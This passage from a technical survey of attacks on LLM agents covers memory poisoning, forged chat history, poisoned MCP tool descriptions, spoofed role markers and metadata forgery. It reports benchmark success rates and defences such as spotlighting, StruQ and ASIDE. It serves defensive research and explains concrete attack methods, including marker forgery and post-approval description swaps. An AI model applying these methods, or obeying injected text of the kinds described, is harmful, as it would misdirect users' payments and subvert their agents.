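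The same study tested a defence that gives every proposed memory record a trust score and stores only those with high scores. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, so the memory was free of malicious records only because it was empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with perfect scores, and 54 of the 82 were malicious. In each run the same model served as both the agent and the guard, so an explanation that misled one had a good chance of misleading the other.

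TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* confuses the two studies. It lists GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B as the models in the original MINJA experiments, but those are the models Sunil and colleagues used.

### Memory as a delayed entry

Memory lets a passage enter the context long after the agent has closed the document it came from. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, describes the process with two equations. Let xₜ be the user's request in session t, τₜ the full record of what the agent did and read in that session, and Mₜ the memory afterwards. Before the session, the retrieval procedure ρ selects some stored material, cₜ. After the session, the update procedure U writes to memory:

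cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

The attacker in this benchmark alters one tool result in one session and does not change the instructions, the user's requests or any later tool result. The agent may copy content from the altered result into its memory and retrieve it in any later session. In that later session, the attacker's content may appear in the context only as a note from the agent's own memory.

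The damage can also accumulate. Suppose the agent reads a forged Harlow email in March and saves the account ending in 9902. In April it pays that account, and the payment is recorded. U may then save a second note saying that the user pays Harlow at 9902. In May the agent finds two notes that agree, although both come from the same forged email.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) got assistants built on recent models to store an invented fact about the user by planting text in documents, web pages and code repositories. This worked in up to 99.8% of trials with GPT-5.5 and up to 95% with Kimi-K2.6. These are the worst results for each model, so typical rates may be lower. The study also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to Promptfoo's catalogue entry *Sleeper Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*.

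A false note stored in an assistant's memory does harm only if a later search retrieves it. One version of the abstract of *Hidden in Memory* reports that the notes led to the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations "among successful injections". Another version gives the same range for notes that the assistant had retrieved. If the second version is correct, the rate at which stored notes cause damage is that range multiplied by the retrieval rate.

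A separate attack, GhostWriter, produced similar results. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticizes an earlier experiment in which the agent had to save the same text hundreds of times, since a memory system that deletes duplicates would defeat it. GhostWriter instead works through untrusted tool inputs that the agent saves during normal operation. Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI's memory* puts GhostWriter's success rates at roughly 98% for storage and 60% for later activation. If the 60% counts only notes that were stored, about 59% of attempts succeed at both steps (0.98 × 0.60). Like the rates for *Hidden in Memory*, this figure leaves out the chance that an agent opens the attacker's material.

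How an agent stores memories also affects how vulnerable they are to tampering. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark covering ten agents, found that a store that keeps whole passages was the most vulnerable because the planted text survives intact. Storing summarized notes weakened the attack somewhat, and a store that breaks text into separate facts was comparatively robust because it diluted the malicious update. Material from tools and other agents corrupted memory more often than material from users did. Some of the benchmark's attacks split the false claim among several records that each look plausible and mislead the agent only when it retrieves them together, so inspecting the records one at a time would not reveal the attack.

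*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving more material helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. In the health-record study, attacks likewise succeeded more often with each increase in the number of records the agent retrieved.

### Effects that appear late

A test run just after an agent reads a false note can give a misleadingly good result if the note does nothing for weeks. In an article republished by Stuff, a University of Regina researcher describes a study with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary. They examined 2,614 simulated trajectories (sequences of steps by agents with memory) under four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering (a planted item waits for a particular cue) and slow drift (behaviour changes gradually).

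In the slow-drift and backdoor attacks, each step could look normal until the effects appeared in later interactions. In some trajectories, the agent's behaviour looked more suspicious at one stage and less suspicious at the next before the attack took effect, so a monitor that cleared the agent once its behaviour improved could clear it too early.

The researchers conclude that testers should follow an agent through a series of interactions. That seems right for finding out whether an attack works, but it is less useful for stopping one, because the agent may already have made the payment by the time the problem appears in the trajectory. The article gives no success rates for the four types, so it supports the claim that effects can be late but doesn't show how often they are.

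### Changing the stored history directly

An intruder who can write to the agent's storage can skip the earlier stages. Patlan, Sheng and Hebbar of Princeton University studied this problem in ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that can manage cryptocurrency. According to d'Oleire Uquillas's *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, they distinguish three routes: a command given to the agent directly, a command placed in outside material, and a change to the agent's saved memory. In the third case, the current request can be genuine and the current documents clean, but the agent still goes wrong because its memory contains events that never happened.

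In the Harlow example, an intruder could edit the session file to add an exchange in which the user confirms that Harlow has moved to 9902. The harness would then send the forged confirmation to the model in the same form as a real one. Restoring an older copy of the file would be a different attack, because every message in it would be genuine.

An attacker can forge records of the agent's own reasoning as well as statements by the user. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) study such records in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*. A forged record contains both a conclusion and the apparent reasoning behind it, so an agent that relies on its earlier work may not re-examine the question.

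Intruders can also delete or rewrite chat messages to hide a lasting change to the assistant or an attempt to extract private information, according to MITRE's *Manipulate User LLM Chat History*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques. They need either the victim's login tokens or direct access to the chat interface. The victim may not notice, because many interfaces, especially desktop ones, load the history only when the conversation is opened.

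Researchers at Cisco found a method, called MemoryTrap, of compromising the memory of Claude Code. In an interview for Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Idan Habler of Cisco explains that the attacker's influence reached persistent memory and other places from which the agent takes trusted instructions. One poisoned entry in shared memory could spread between sessions, between users and to subagents, which a main agent starts to handle parts of a job. Cisco disclosed the flaw, and it has been fixed. MemoryTrap was a demonstration, and the interview describes no attack on actual users.

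More broadly, Habler argues that an agent reading another agent's memory takes on any false material stored there without seeing the document it came from. He recommends checking data whenever it moves between agents and recording where every memory came from.

### How a summary loses the source

Compaction can separate a claim from its source even when nobody tampers with the storage. Suppose the forged Harlow email is the twelfth item in a long session. The harness marks it as a tool result, and the model can see the sender's address. When the context fills up, the harness prompts the model for a summary, and the model writes "Harlow Supplies: account ending 9902". The summary accurately reports what the email contained but doesn't mention the email, so the claim now appears in text that the model wrote and the harness inserted.

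The agent cannot recover the lost detail in the next context. *AI Agent Memory Poisoning*, a post by the software consultancy Convective, observes that for the new context "the summary is the only past there is". If the agent later saves the line to memory, the note lists the agent as its author. If a subagent reads the note, the number appears to come from another agent. In three routine steps, a claim from an outsider's email has become part of the agent's own knowledge. Habler uses the term "trust laundering" for a similar process, in which untrusted data mixes with trusted data and becomes hard to trace.

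A developer can tell the model to preserve the source of every claim. This would help, but the model would still write the attribution itself, and it could name the wrong email or drop the attribution in the next round of compaction.

Evidence is mixed on whether summarizing removes harmful content. The *MemPoison* benchmark found that summarized notes weakened attacks to some extent. A different paper with the same main title, *MemPoison* (2026), presents an attack designed to survive the rewriting. It exploits models' tendency to copy named entities, such as people and companies, word for word, by using a trigger that imitates a name. Both findings can hold if rewriting makes an attacker's argument less clear but keeps the names in it. In an attack on a travel assistant, only the name of the fake firm needs to survive. Numbers may be less likely to survive, given the poor recall that Tirmazi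 and colleagues measured after compaction, though an attacker can always try again.

Cryptographic checks come too late to catch the forged account number, because they would protect it along with the rest of the summary. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin and Hao, 2026) concludes that systems must record provenance and versions when they store a memory, because checks added at retrieval or execution cannot provide robust security alone. If the system did not record that 9902 came from an email, a later check can examine only the text of the note.

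### Attempts outside the laboratory

Most of the evidence on memory poisoning comes from researchers attacking their own test systems, but Microsoft (2026) found numerous links on the open web meant to plant lasting product recommendations in AI assistants. When a person clicks a button on a web page, the link opens an assistant with a message already in the user's text box. The message contains the request the person wanted to make, plus an instruction to remember a certain company as the best choice. In Microsoft's example, the assistant later recommends that company for a large business investment.

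This method violates the common assumption that users write the user messages. A marketer wrote the instruction, but it reaches the model as a user message, with the priority that the harness gives to users. A record of the message's origin would list the correct channel but wrongly name the user as the author.

Microsoft based its findings on patterns on the public web and signals from Defender, its security software. The findings show that companies and others are trying the technique, but not how many assistants saved the recommendation or how many people followed it. The content is milder than in the laboratory studies, since it is mainly meant to bias later advice.

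David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Conscia, told IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers are not yet using memory poisoning broadly and that researchers account for most demonstrations. His account is consistent with Microsoft's report if promotional links are the main use so far. Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed, because a victim who loses money in May has little reason to suspect an email the agent read in March.

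## Tampering through metadata

The harness and the model use metadata, such as a text's date, sender or role, to decide which text to believe and whose instructions to follow. Tampering with metadata can therefore change how the agent treats all the surrounding text, while a planted account number changes only one fact. A harness often applies a simple rule to metadata, such as using the newest record, without checking the content. An attacker who controls the metadata can then get a false record accepted without making its content more convincing.

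Most metadata begins as somebody's claim. The sender's software writes the date on an email, and a tool's developer writes the tool's description. Once the harness has copied these claims into structured fields, they look like data the harness generated itself.

### Tool descriptors

Many tool descriptors reach the agent over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Each tool supplier runs a program called a server, and a client in the agent's harness connects to it and requests a list of tools. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, the server replies with a descriptor for each tool, and the harness puts the descriptors in the context so that the model can choose a tool.

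The descriptor therefore reaches the model before any tool has run. Suppose the user installs a currency converter whose description includes an instruction to look up payees' account numbers on a certain web page before making a payment. The user asks the agent to pay Harlow in pounds. The agent has no reason to call the converter, but the model has read its description, so the agent may fetch account number 9902 from the web page and pass it to the genuine payment tool. The converter would not appear in a log of the tool calls. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, a 2026 threat analysis, describes the same path, in which the client stores the descriptions without validating them and the model reads them alongside the user's request.

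*MCP-ITP* (2026) credits Beurer-Kellner and Fischer with first showing how serious this attack is. It also reports that earlier injection methods work much less well in a tool description than in a tool's output, so attackers have had to develop separate techniques.

A poisoned tool description can also work without containing an instruction. *TRUSTDESC* (2026) distinguishes explicit poisoning, which a detector that looks for suspicious commands may catch, from implicit poisoning, in which a harmless-looking description makes the model prefer the attacker's tool. *MCP-DPT* (2026) gives the example "recommended for all tasks". *TRUSTDESC* proposes generating descriptions from the tool's code instead of accepting the developer's. This requires access to the code, which the user of a remote server normally doesn't have.

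The March 2025 version of the MCP specification, in a copy hosted by Glama (2025), advises developers to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and to get the user's consent before calling any tool. That consent is informed only if the user sees the same text as the model. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) studies a way to hide text from the user in characters that the approval screen does not show. Model Context Protocol's *mcp types*, part of the documentation for its Python software, warns that a server reports its own identity, including its name, and that developers should never base security decisions on it.

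### How often poisoned descriptors work

Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, tested nine models in the same simulated agent so that differences in results would come from the models rather than the harness. The benchmark has 25 attack types with five scenarios each, and every model ran each scenario three times, for 3,375 trials. Two of the attack types work through tool descriptions. One makes the agent call an unnecessary tool before the one it needs, and the other changes the arguments the user supplied.

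| Model | Unnecessary call | Changed arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 80% | 100% |
| Grok 4.3 | 80% | 93.3% |
| Llama-3.2 (3B) | 0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen-2.5 (3B) | 0% | 20% |
| Mean | 51.9% | 43.0% |

Each model's figure comes from only 15 trials. The benchmark also includes an attack called "tool poisoning", but it involves fabricated validation results, so its 26.7% rate doesn't measure attacks through descriptors.

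MCPTox, an earlier benchmark with 1,348 malicious cases based on 45 real servers, found that more capable models are often easier to exploit, according to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026). Later results only partly support this. In *COPEX*, the two smallest models never made the unnecessary call, perhaps because they are worse at following multi-step directions in general. But Claude Opus 4.7 resisted both attacks better than the older GPT-4.1. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared two older models with three newer ones on tools that web pages offer to agents. Each of the five attacks that relied on a tool's description succeeded equally or less often, on average, against the newer models. How a developer trains a model probably matters as much as the model's general ability.

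The user may not notice the attack, because an agent can carry out the attacker's instruction and still finish the user's task. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) measured both outcomes on models from 2024 and 2025. In its command-execution cases, GPT-4o carried out the attack 98% of the time and completed the user's request 99% of the time.

Screening the descriptions helped little. Birhan and colleagues had a second model examine each descriptor and remove any it flagged. For the four models in this test, the rate of unnecessary calls did not change, and the average rate of changed arguments fell from 55% to 50%. With five runs per model and attack, the five-point drop could easily be due to chance.

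### Changes after approval

In a rug pull, a tool's description changes after the user has approved the tool. The user reads the currency converter's description on Monday, finds nothing wrong and approves the tool. On Thursday the server returns a new description under the same name, now with the instruction about payees. If the harness stored the approval only under the tool's name, the new text enters the context under Monday's approval. *MCP-DPT* groups this attack with malicious automatic updates.

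MCP allows servers to change their tools because developers need to fix and extend them. The version released in July 2026 removed sessions and let servers attach a time limit to a tool list, which tells the client how long it may reuse its copy (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Lists also may no longer vary from one connection to another (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). This will make honest servers more predictable, but a dishonest one can break the rule and show a reviewer a different list. Similarly, Model Context Protocol's draft specification recommends that servers notify subscribed clients of changes, but an attacker has no reason to do so.

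The client therefore has to detect the change itself. It can compare each new descriptor with a digest of the approved one and ask the user for approval again when they differ. Honest developers also edit descriptions, so most of these requests will be about harmless changes. A one-time scan has the same timing problem as approval. The scanner in *COPEX* examined a descriptor only at registration, so it could not detect later changes. Comparing digests also can't detect a change in what the tool does if the server keeps the descriptor the same.

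### Role markers and message identifiers

A chat template is a set of formatting rules that marks the start and end of each message with special tokens, which are vocabulary entries reserved for that purpose, and adds the name of the role. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model could identify the source of any passage by finding the last special token before it and reading the role that follows that token. This method is reliable only if outsiders cannot put special tokens in their own text.

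Attackers can often forge the markers that separate the parts of a model's context. The developers of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, publish the spelling of every marker. If an email contains the text that marks the start of a user's turn, the tokenizer (the program that converts text into tokens) may convert it into the marker's special token. The model then receives the rest of the email as a message from the user. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) tested the tokenizers of 256 popular chat models and found that a marker could be forged in all of them. A standard setting encodes the markers as ordinary text when they appear in a message, but 56.6% of the tokenizers remained vulnerable with it on. The setting covers only tokens that the developer has declared special, and many developers leave out the markers around tool calls, tool results and reasoning.

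In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models identical injected text and varied only whether the forged markers were encoded as real tokens or as ordinary text. On three of four model families, encoding them as ordinary text lowered the attack's success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points. On the fourth, Qwen3-8B, the difference was eight points in one type of attack and almost nothing in the other, because the model recognized the forged turn from its wording. An attacker who searched for other spellings could raise the success rate to within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the undefended rate.

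Imitation markers also fool models that companies run on their own servers, where the text reaches the model as ordinary characters. Edelman and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks. They compared how often a model carried out a malicious request from the user with how often it did so when the request was in a tool result disguised as a user message. Claude Opus 5 complied with forged requests about as often as real ones (29.7% and 28.6%), while Claude Opus 4.8 complied with forged requests less often (22.0% and 34.8%). In a second test with harmless tasks, the forged request succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. The tools in the AgentDojo test did not filter or escape any characters in the attacker's text, so an agent whose tools do may be safer.

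Edelman and colleagues found that models use both the style and the structure of a passage to judge who wrote it, and that different models weigh the two differently. Style was the stronger cue in Ye and colleagues' work. When Edelman and colleagues taught a small model to ignore misleading style, it relied more on structure, including fake structure, which suggests one reason why training has not fixed the problem.

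### Escaping and validation

A harness can delete markers from outside text, replace them with a placeholder or substitute similar-looking characters. All three methods damage legitimate text, such as a programmer's question about chat templates. When Yang and colleagues asked models to copy, count or redact markers in a block of text, accuracy was 2.2% after deletion, 23.0% with placeholders and 24.1% with substitute characters. General-purpose escaping can also miss markers. HTML escaping, for example, changes angle brackets but not the square brackets that some models' markers use. Before calling any model, *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) counts how many markers survive escaping, which depends only on the escaping function and the spelling of the markers.

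Yang and colleagues instead use separate encoders for the template and the messages. Let C be the set of control tokens and E the encoder for message text. The encoder has no entry that leads from a string to a control token, so for every text t,

E(t) ∩ C = ∅.

Accuracy on the same copying and counting tasks rose from 8.5% under ordinary encoding to 59.9%. The guarantee covers tokens, not how the model responds to the text. With a bare task instruction, forged user turns succeeded 92.8% of the time, down from 99.9%. The success rate of forged tool results fell from 33.1% to 7.4%, but that of forged system messages rose from 46.9% to 68.0%. The method helped more when the system message included an instruction to treat the user's message as data. On Ministral-3-8B, for example, forged turns then succeeded 23.3% of the time instead of 99.0%.

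The harness must also check the list of messages itself. The procedure below combines safe encoding with the well-formedness condition, and the harness can run it before every call to the model.

```
open = {}, seen = {}, previous = START
for each item in the history, in order:
    reject if item.role differs from the role allowed for its logged source
    reject if item.role may not follow previous
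    if item is a tool call:
        reject if item.call_id is in seen
        add item.call_id to seen and to open
    if item is a tool result:
        reject if item.call_id is not in open
        remove item.call_id from open
    reject if E(item.text) contains a control token
    previous = item.role
reject if open is not empty
```

The source in the third line must come from the harness's log. A message presented as coming from the user fails the check if it arrived through the email tool. The last line requires a result for every call, so when a user interrupts a running tool, the harness must add a result that records the cancellation.

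MCP has its own identifiers for requests between client and server. Under the draft specification, a client that retries a request with extra input must give the retry a new identifier. The harness therefore has to record that both requests belong to the same tool call, or it will reject a legitimate result.

These checks would catch a fabricated tool result that matches no open call, but not one that copies an open identifier and arrives before the real result. In *COPEX*, attacks with fabricated protocol responses succeeded in 56.3% of trials, ranging from 0% with Claude Opus 4.7 to 100% with Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 Mini. The checks also miss an email that imitates a user's message in plain words. For that case, Edelman and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify, from the model's internal activations, which role the model assigns to each passage. If the model treats part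 of a tool result as the user's words, the classifier's output will differ from the harness's record, and the harness can raise an alarm. This method requires access to the activations.

### Dates, senders and scores

Metadata matters most when two documents disagree. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) presents a search system that adds the source, author, version, date and several scores to each document it places in the context. The system prompts the model to prefer the source with higher confidence when documents conflict. The confidence score depends on the source's authority, the document's age and user feedback. In the paper's example, a wiki page by an established author scores 0.90 and a chat message from an intern scores 0.267.

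Suppose Harlow's October invoice asks for payment to "the usual account", and the agent searches the user's files for earlier invoices. It finds a genuine one that lists 4417 and a forged one that lists 9902. The harness ranks them with an invented but typical formula, in which authority is a number from 0 to 1:

score = authority × (1 − age in days / 100)

| Invoice | Authority of sender | Age | Score |
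|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, 4417 | 0.9 | 50 days | 0.45 |
| Forged, 9902, true properties | 0.5 | 40 days | 0.30 |
| Forged, 9902, date changed to today | 0.5 | 0 days | 0.50 |
| Forged, 9902, sender changed to Harlow | 0.9 | 40 days | 0.54 |

The forged invoice ranks below the genuine one when its date and sender are accurate. Changing either the date or the sender is enough to rank it first, even though the account number and the rest of the text stay the same. If the harness passes only the top result to the model, the model has no indication that the two invoices conflict.

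The harness can avoid part of this problem by using metadata it recorded itself, such as when a file arrived and which account uploaded it. The date printed on an invoice and the author named in a file's properties are instead part of the document's content. Arrival times can still mislead, because if someone copies an old folder into the store, every file in it looks new.

File names need the same caution. Anyone could have named a file "Harlow bank details, approved by finance", and the agent can read that claim of approval in a list of files without opening the document. Scores are harder to forge directly because the harness computes them, but an attacker can influence their inputs. For example, an attacker can raise a document's similarity score by wording it like the expected query, or use several fake accounts to give it good feedback.

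### A gate that reads declarations

Some harnesses use metadata to decide which tools the model may see. MCP has had optional annotations for such decisions since 2025. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) explains that a server can use them to describe a tool as read-only or destructive, for example. A harness could hide destructive tools until a task requires them, so that a model following an injected instruction would have none to call. This protection depends on the server describing its tools accurately.

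Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, examine this problem in a gate they designed earlier. Each tool has a contract that declares its preconditions (what must be true before it runs), its effects (what will be true afterwards), its cost, its risk level and the authorization it needs. The gate finds the series of tools with the lowest total cost that leads from the current state to the user's goal, then shows the model only the next tool in it. If that tool is risky, the gate also checks for authorization.

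Suppose the user asks only when Harlow's invoice is due. The shortest route to the answer is an email search, so the gate hides the payment tool. An attacker who relabels the payment tool as low-risk gains nothing, because the tool still doesn't help find the date. But if the attacker forges the tool's contract to say that it can run immediately and produces the due date, the tool becomes a one-step route to the goal. The gate then shows the tool to the model, and an injected instruction can trigger a payment.

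Iyer and Suresh Babu conclude that a forged effect is more dangerous than a forged risk label. In their main test, changing only the risk label exposed none of eight dangerous tools, while a contract with forged effects exposed all eight. A further test that changed one field at a time supports a narrower claim, because false effects alone never succeeded, while a false risk label alone succeeded 25% of the time. Only false effects combined with false preconditions succeeded every time, so a defender has to protect both fields.

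Their defence, ContractGuard, sits between the list of tools and the gate. It rejects contracts without a trusted signature, compares the important fields with a trusted reference copy, and discards any effect that a tool produces but did not declare. They tested it with 100 simulated tools and an agent that obeys every injected instruction, trying all 256 combinations of their attack options against each of the eight dangerous tools. At least one combination worked against each of seven tools when ContractGuard used only the first one or two checks, but none worked when it used all three. The eighth tool transfers funds, and the agent could legitimately get permission to use it, so reaching it did not count as an attack. The search also exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which an attacker could defeat by keeping a trusted signature and emptying the list of required authorizations.

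Tests on six current models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Amazon Nova Premier, showed the same pattern. Without ContractGuard, attacks using forged contracts succeeded in all 24 trials per model, and attacks using tools with undeclared effects succeeded in 88%. Neither attack succeeded with ContractGuard.

ContractGuard's perfect score mainly confirms that the software works as designed, because it replaces forged fields with values from a reference copy that the attacker is assumed to be unable to change. Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge that an attacker who alters the reference copy defeats the system. The copy can also be wrong from the start if it records a dishonest developer's own account of the tool. Their simulation contains no real external actions, and they did not test descriptions that persuade the model without changing which tools it can see.

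The check on effects also runs after the tool has finished. If the payment tool sends Harlow's money to 9902 and reports an effect it never declared, ContractGuard can keep that effect out of later decisions but cannot recover the money. For irreversible actions, Iyer and Suresh Babu recommend another control before the tool runs, such as a dry run or human confirmation.

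## Provenance tags written into the prompt

A provenance tag is a mark that a harness writes into the prompt to show the model where a segment came from. It might be a pair of brackets around an email, a symbol between the words, a role name, or a change to the numbers that represent each word inside the model. All of these rely on the model to act on the tag, usually by declining to follow instructions in text from outside sources.

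Suppose the forged Harlow email contains the line "Pay account 9902" and, below it, a request for AI systems to update Harlow's stored contact details. The harness tags both as coming from the email tool. Tagging can still fail if the forger imitates a more trusted tag, or if the model reads the genuine tag and follows the request anyway.

### Delimiters and spotlighting

The simplest tag is a delimiter, which marks the start and end of a passage. The system prompt names the marks and tells the model never to obey anything between them. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports tests at Microsoft of delimiters and two stronger methods, datamarking and encoding, and calls all three spotlighting. Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so the tag is visible throughout the passage. Encoding rewrites the passage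 in a code that the model can read, such as base64, which represents text with a fixed set of 64 characters.

| Method | What the model receives | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | `<<Pay account 9902>>` | An outsider can type the closing mark |
| Datamarking | `Pay^account^9902` | Text without spaces gets no marks |
| Encoding | `UGF5IGFjY291bnQgOTkwMg==` | With a simple code, an outsider can prepare text that the encoding turns into a readable command |

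Because delimiters are easy to forge, Hines and colleagues advise against using them alone. For datamarking, they suggest a new random string for each call, inserted at random positions. If the string has k characters drawn from a set of N, an outsider has a 1/Nᵏ chance of guessing it, or one in 3.2 million for five characters from a set of 20. For encoding, they prefer base64 to a simple letter-substitution cipher. Anyone can decode base64, so they are wrong to call it one-way. It is still harder to exploit, because a forger would need an email whose base64 form reads as a command, and base64 output has no spaces.

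The experiment used 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing a variation of one attack that told the model to drop its task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized the documents without protection, the attack succeeded more than half the time. A warning in the system prompt barely helped. Delimiters roughly halved the success rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to 0.0%. When the model answered questions about the documents instead, the rates were 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

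Datamarking did not reduce accuracy on four standard language tests. Encoding badly impaired GPT-3.5 Turbo, though GPT-4 handled it well, and models sometimes made decoding mistakes. Such a mistake in an account number could send Harlow's money to a stranger even without an attack. The attacks in this experiment were fixed in advance, so none adapted to spotlighting.

Hines and colleagues could not explain why spotlighting works. Google later tried a version that inserts a special token every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger an attack. If that is the explanation, the mark protects the model more by garbling the command than by identifying its source. Microsoft uses spotlighting alongside hardened system prompts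 and a separate detector, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

### Training on an instruction hierarchy

Spotlighting explains the tag in the prompt and relies on the model to follow the explanation. Developers can also train a model to respond to the role markers that chat models already use, as Wallace, Xiao and colleagues did at OpenAI in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). OpenAI's models still use their ranking, which puts tool results at the bottom, but with a developer role added. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction if it fits with the higher-ranking ones, and otherwise ignore it or refuse.

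The researchers generated the training examples automatically. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placed the pieces at different ranks. They then trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the system message. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to give the answer it would have given without seeing the lower-ranking text. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting.

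This scheme leaves the wording of the Harlow email unchanged and uses the tool role of the message containing it as the tag. The model is trained to ignore the sentence about contact details and continue with the payment. The line with the account number is a different problem, because the agent needs an account number to make the payment, and a ranking of whose instructions to follow doesn't determine which source to trust for facts such as that number.

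Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared it with a model trained similarly but without the hierarchy examples. Robustness improved by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on types of attack they had kept out of training, including injections through tools other than a browser. Training also worked much better than a system message explaining the ranks. But the trained model refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks. The test attacks did not adapt to the trained model, and Wallace and colleagues expected that powerful attacks would still succeed.

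OpenAI reports that further training of this kind raised GPT-5 Mini's score on conflicts between system and user messages from 0.84 to 0.95, while its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86. The model also became somewhat worse at ordinary conversation, as its win rate in chat comparisons with the older o1 fell from 0.71 to 0.66. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and accounts for the severity of each violation during training.

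A wrong tag becomes more dangerous as models are better trained to follow privileged roles. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that models learn to give text in these roles more influence even from ordinary training data, in which they nearly always follow the system prompt. If a harness puts a summary of the Harlow email in the system message, this training gives the forger's claims more influence over the model.

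### Structured queries

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection to a trick on old telephone networks, which sent control signals as tones on the same line as the caller's voice. Callers got free calls by playing one of these tones with a toy whistle from a cereal box. Engineers solved the problem by separating the signals from the voices. StruQ similarly accepts the developer's prompt and the outside data as two separate inputs.

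A program called the front end joins these inputs with reserved markers. It first deletes any markers that appear in the data, repeating until none remain, because deleting one marker can bring together the two halves of another. The Harlow email therefore reaches the model after a data marker, and its author cannot insert the marker that would begin a new prompt.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-7B and Mistral-7B to obey only the prompt. Half of the training examples were ordinary. Most of the others had an extra instruction in the data, sometimes after a fake reply and imitation markers, and the correct answer ignored that instruction. They then tested whether an injected command could make the models print a particular word.

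| Attack | Llama, undefended | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most successful handwritten attack | 96% | 1% | 96% | 2% |
| Automated search by a language model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Automated search using the target's internals | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. Chen and colleagues also attacked their own system with markers that differed slightly from the real ones, but these attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. The automated searches, which tailored their wording to each task, succeeded much more often. The front end can guarantee that no reserved marker in the email reaches the model, but only training discourages the model from obeying a command written in plain words.

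### A different representation for data

With role markers and with StruQ, the tag comes at the start of a passage, and the model has to keep track of it through a long email. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, attach the tag to every token. A language model begins by converting each token into an embedding, and in a standard model the word "pay" has the same embedding in the user's request as in an email. ASIDE uses two versions. If E(x) is the usual embedding of token x and R is a fixed rotation, then

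embedding of x = E(x) in an instruction, and R·E(x) in data.

The rotation takes the numbers in each embedding two at a time and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). If the usual embedding of "pay" began with 0.3 and 0.8, the copy in the Harlow email would begin with −0.8 and 0.3. The same rotation would apply to every other token in the email, including those in the account number.

The software around the model decides which tokens to rotate according to their source. An attacker can't undo the rotation by writing something in an email, so they can't forge the tag as long as the software classifies the segment correctly. This is easy for an email but harder for a memory note that mixes the user's wishes with facts from a supplier.

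Zverev and colleagues applied ASIDE to six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained them on about 52,000 examples, none of which contained an attack. For comparison, they trained standard versions whose prompts had markers around the data and an explanation of the markers. They tested all the models on four sets of indirect injections.

| Test set | Standard model | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
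| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, attacks of familiar types | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, attacks of unfamiliar types | 45% | 36% |

These averages hide large differences between models. On the last test set, the attack success rate fell from 45.3% to 7.6% for Qwen3 8B but rose from 45.3% to 50.2% for Llama 2 7B. The tests used existing benchmarks and single exchanges, so they do not show how ASIDE would perform in an agent with a long history or against an attacker who adapts to it.

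### Attackers who adapt

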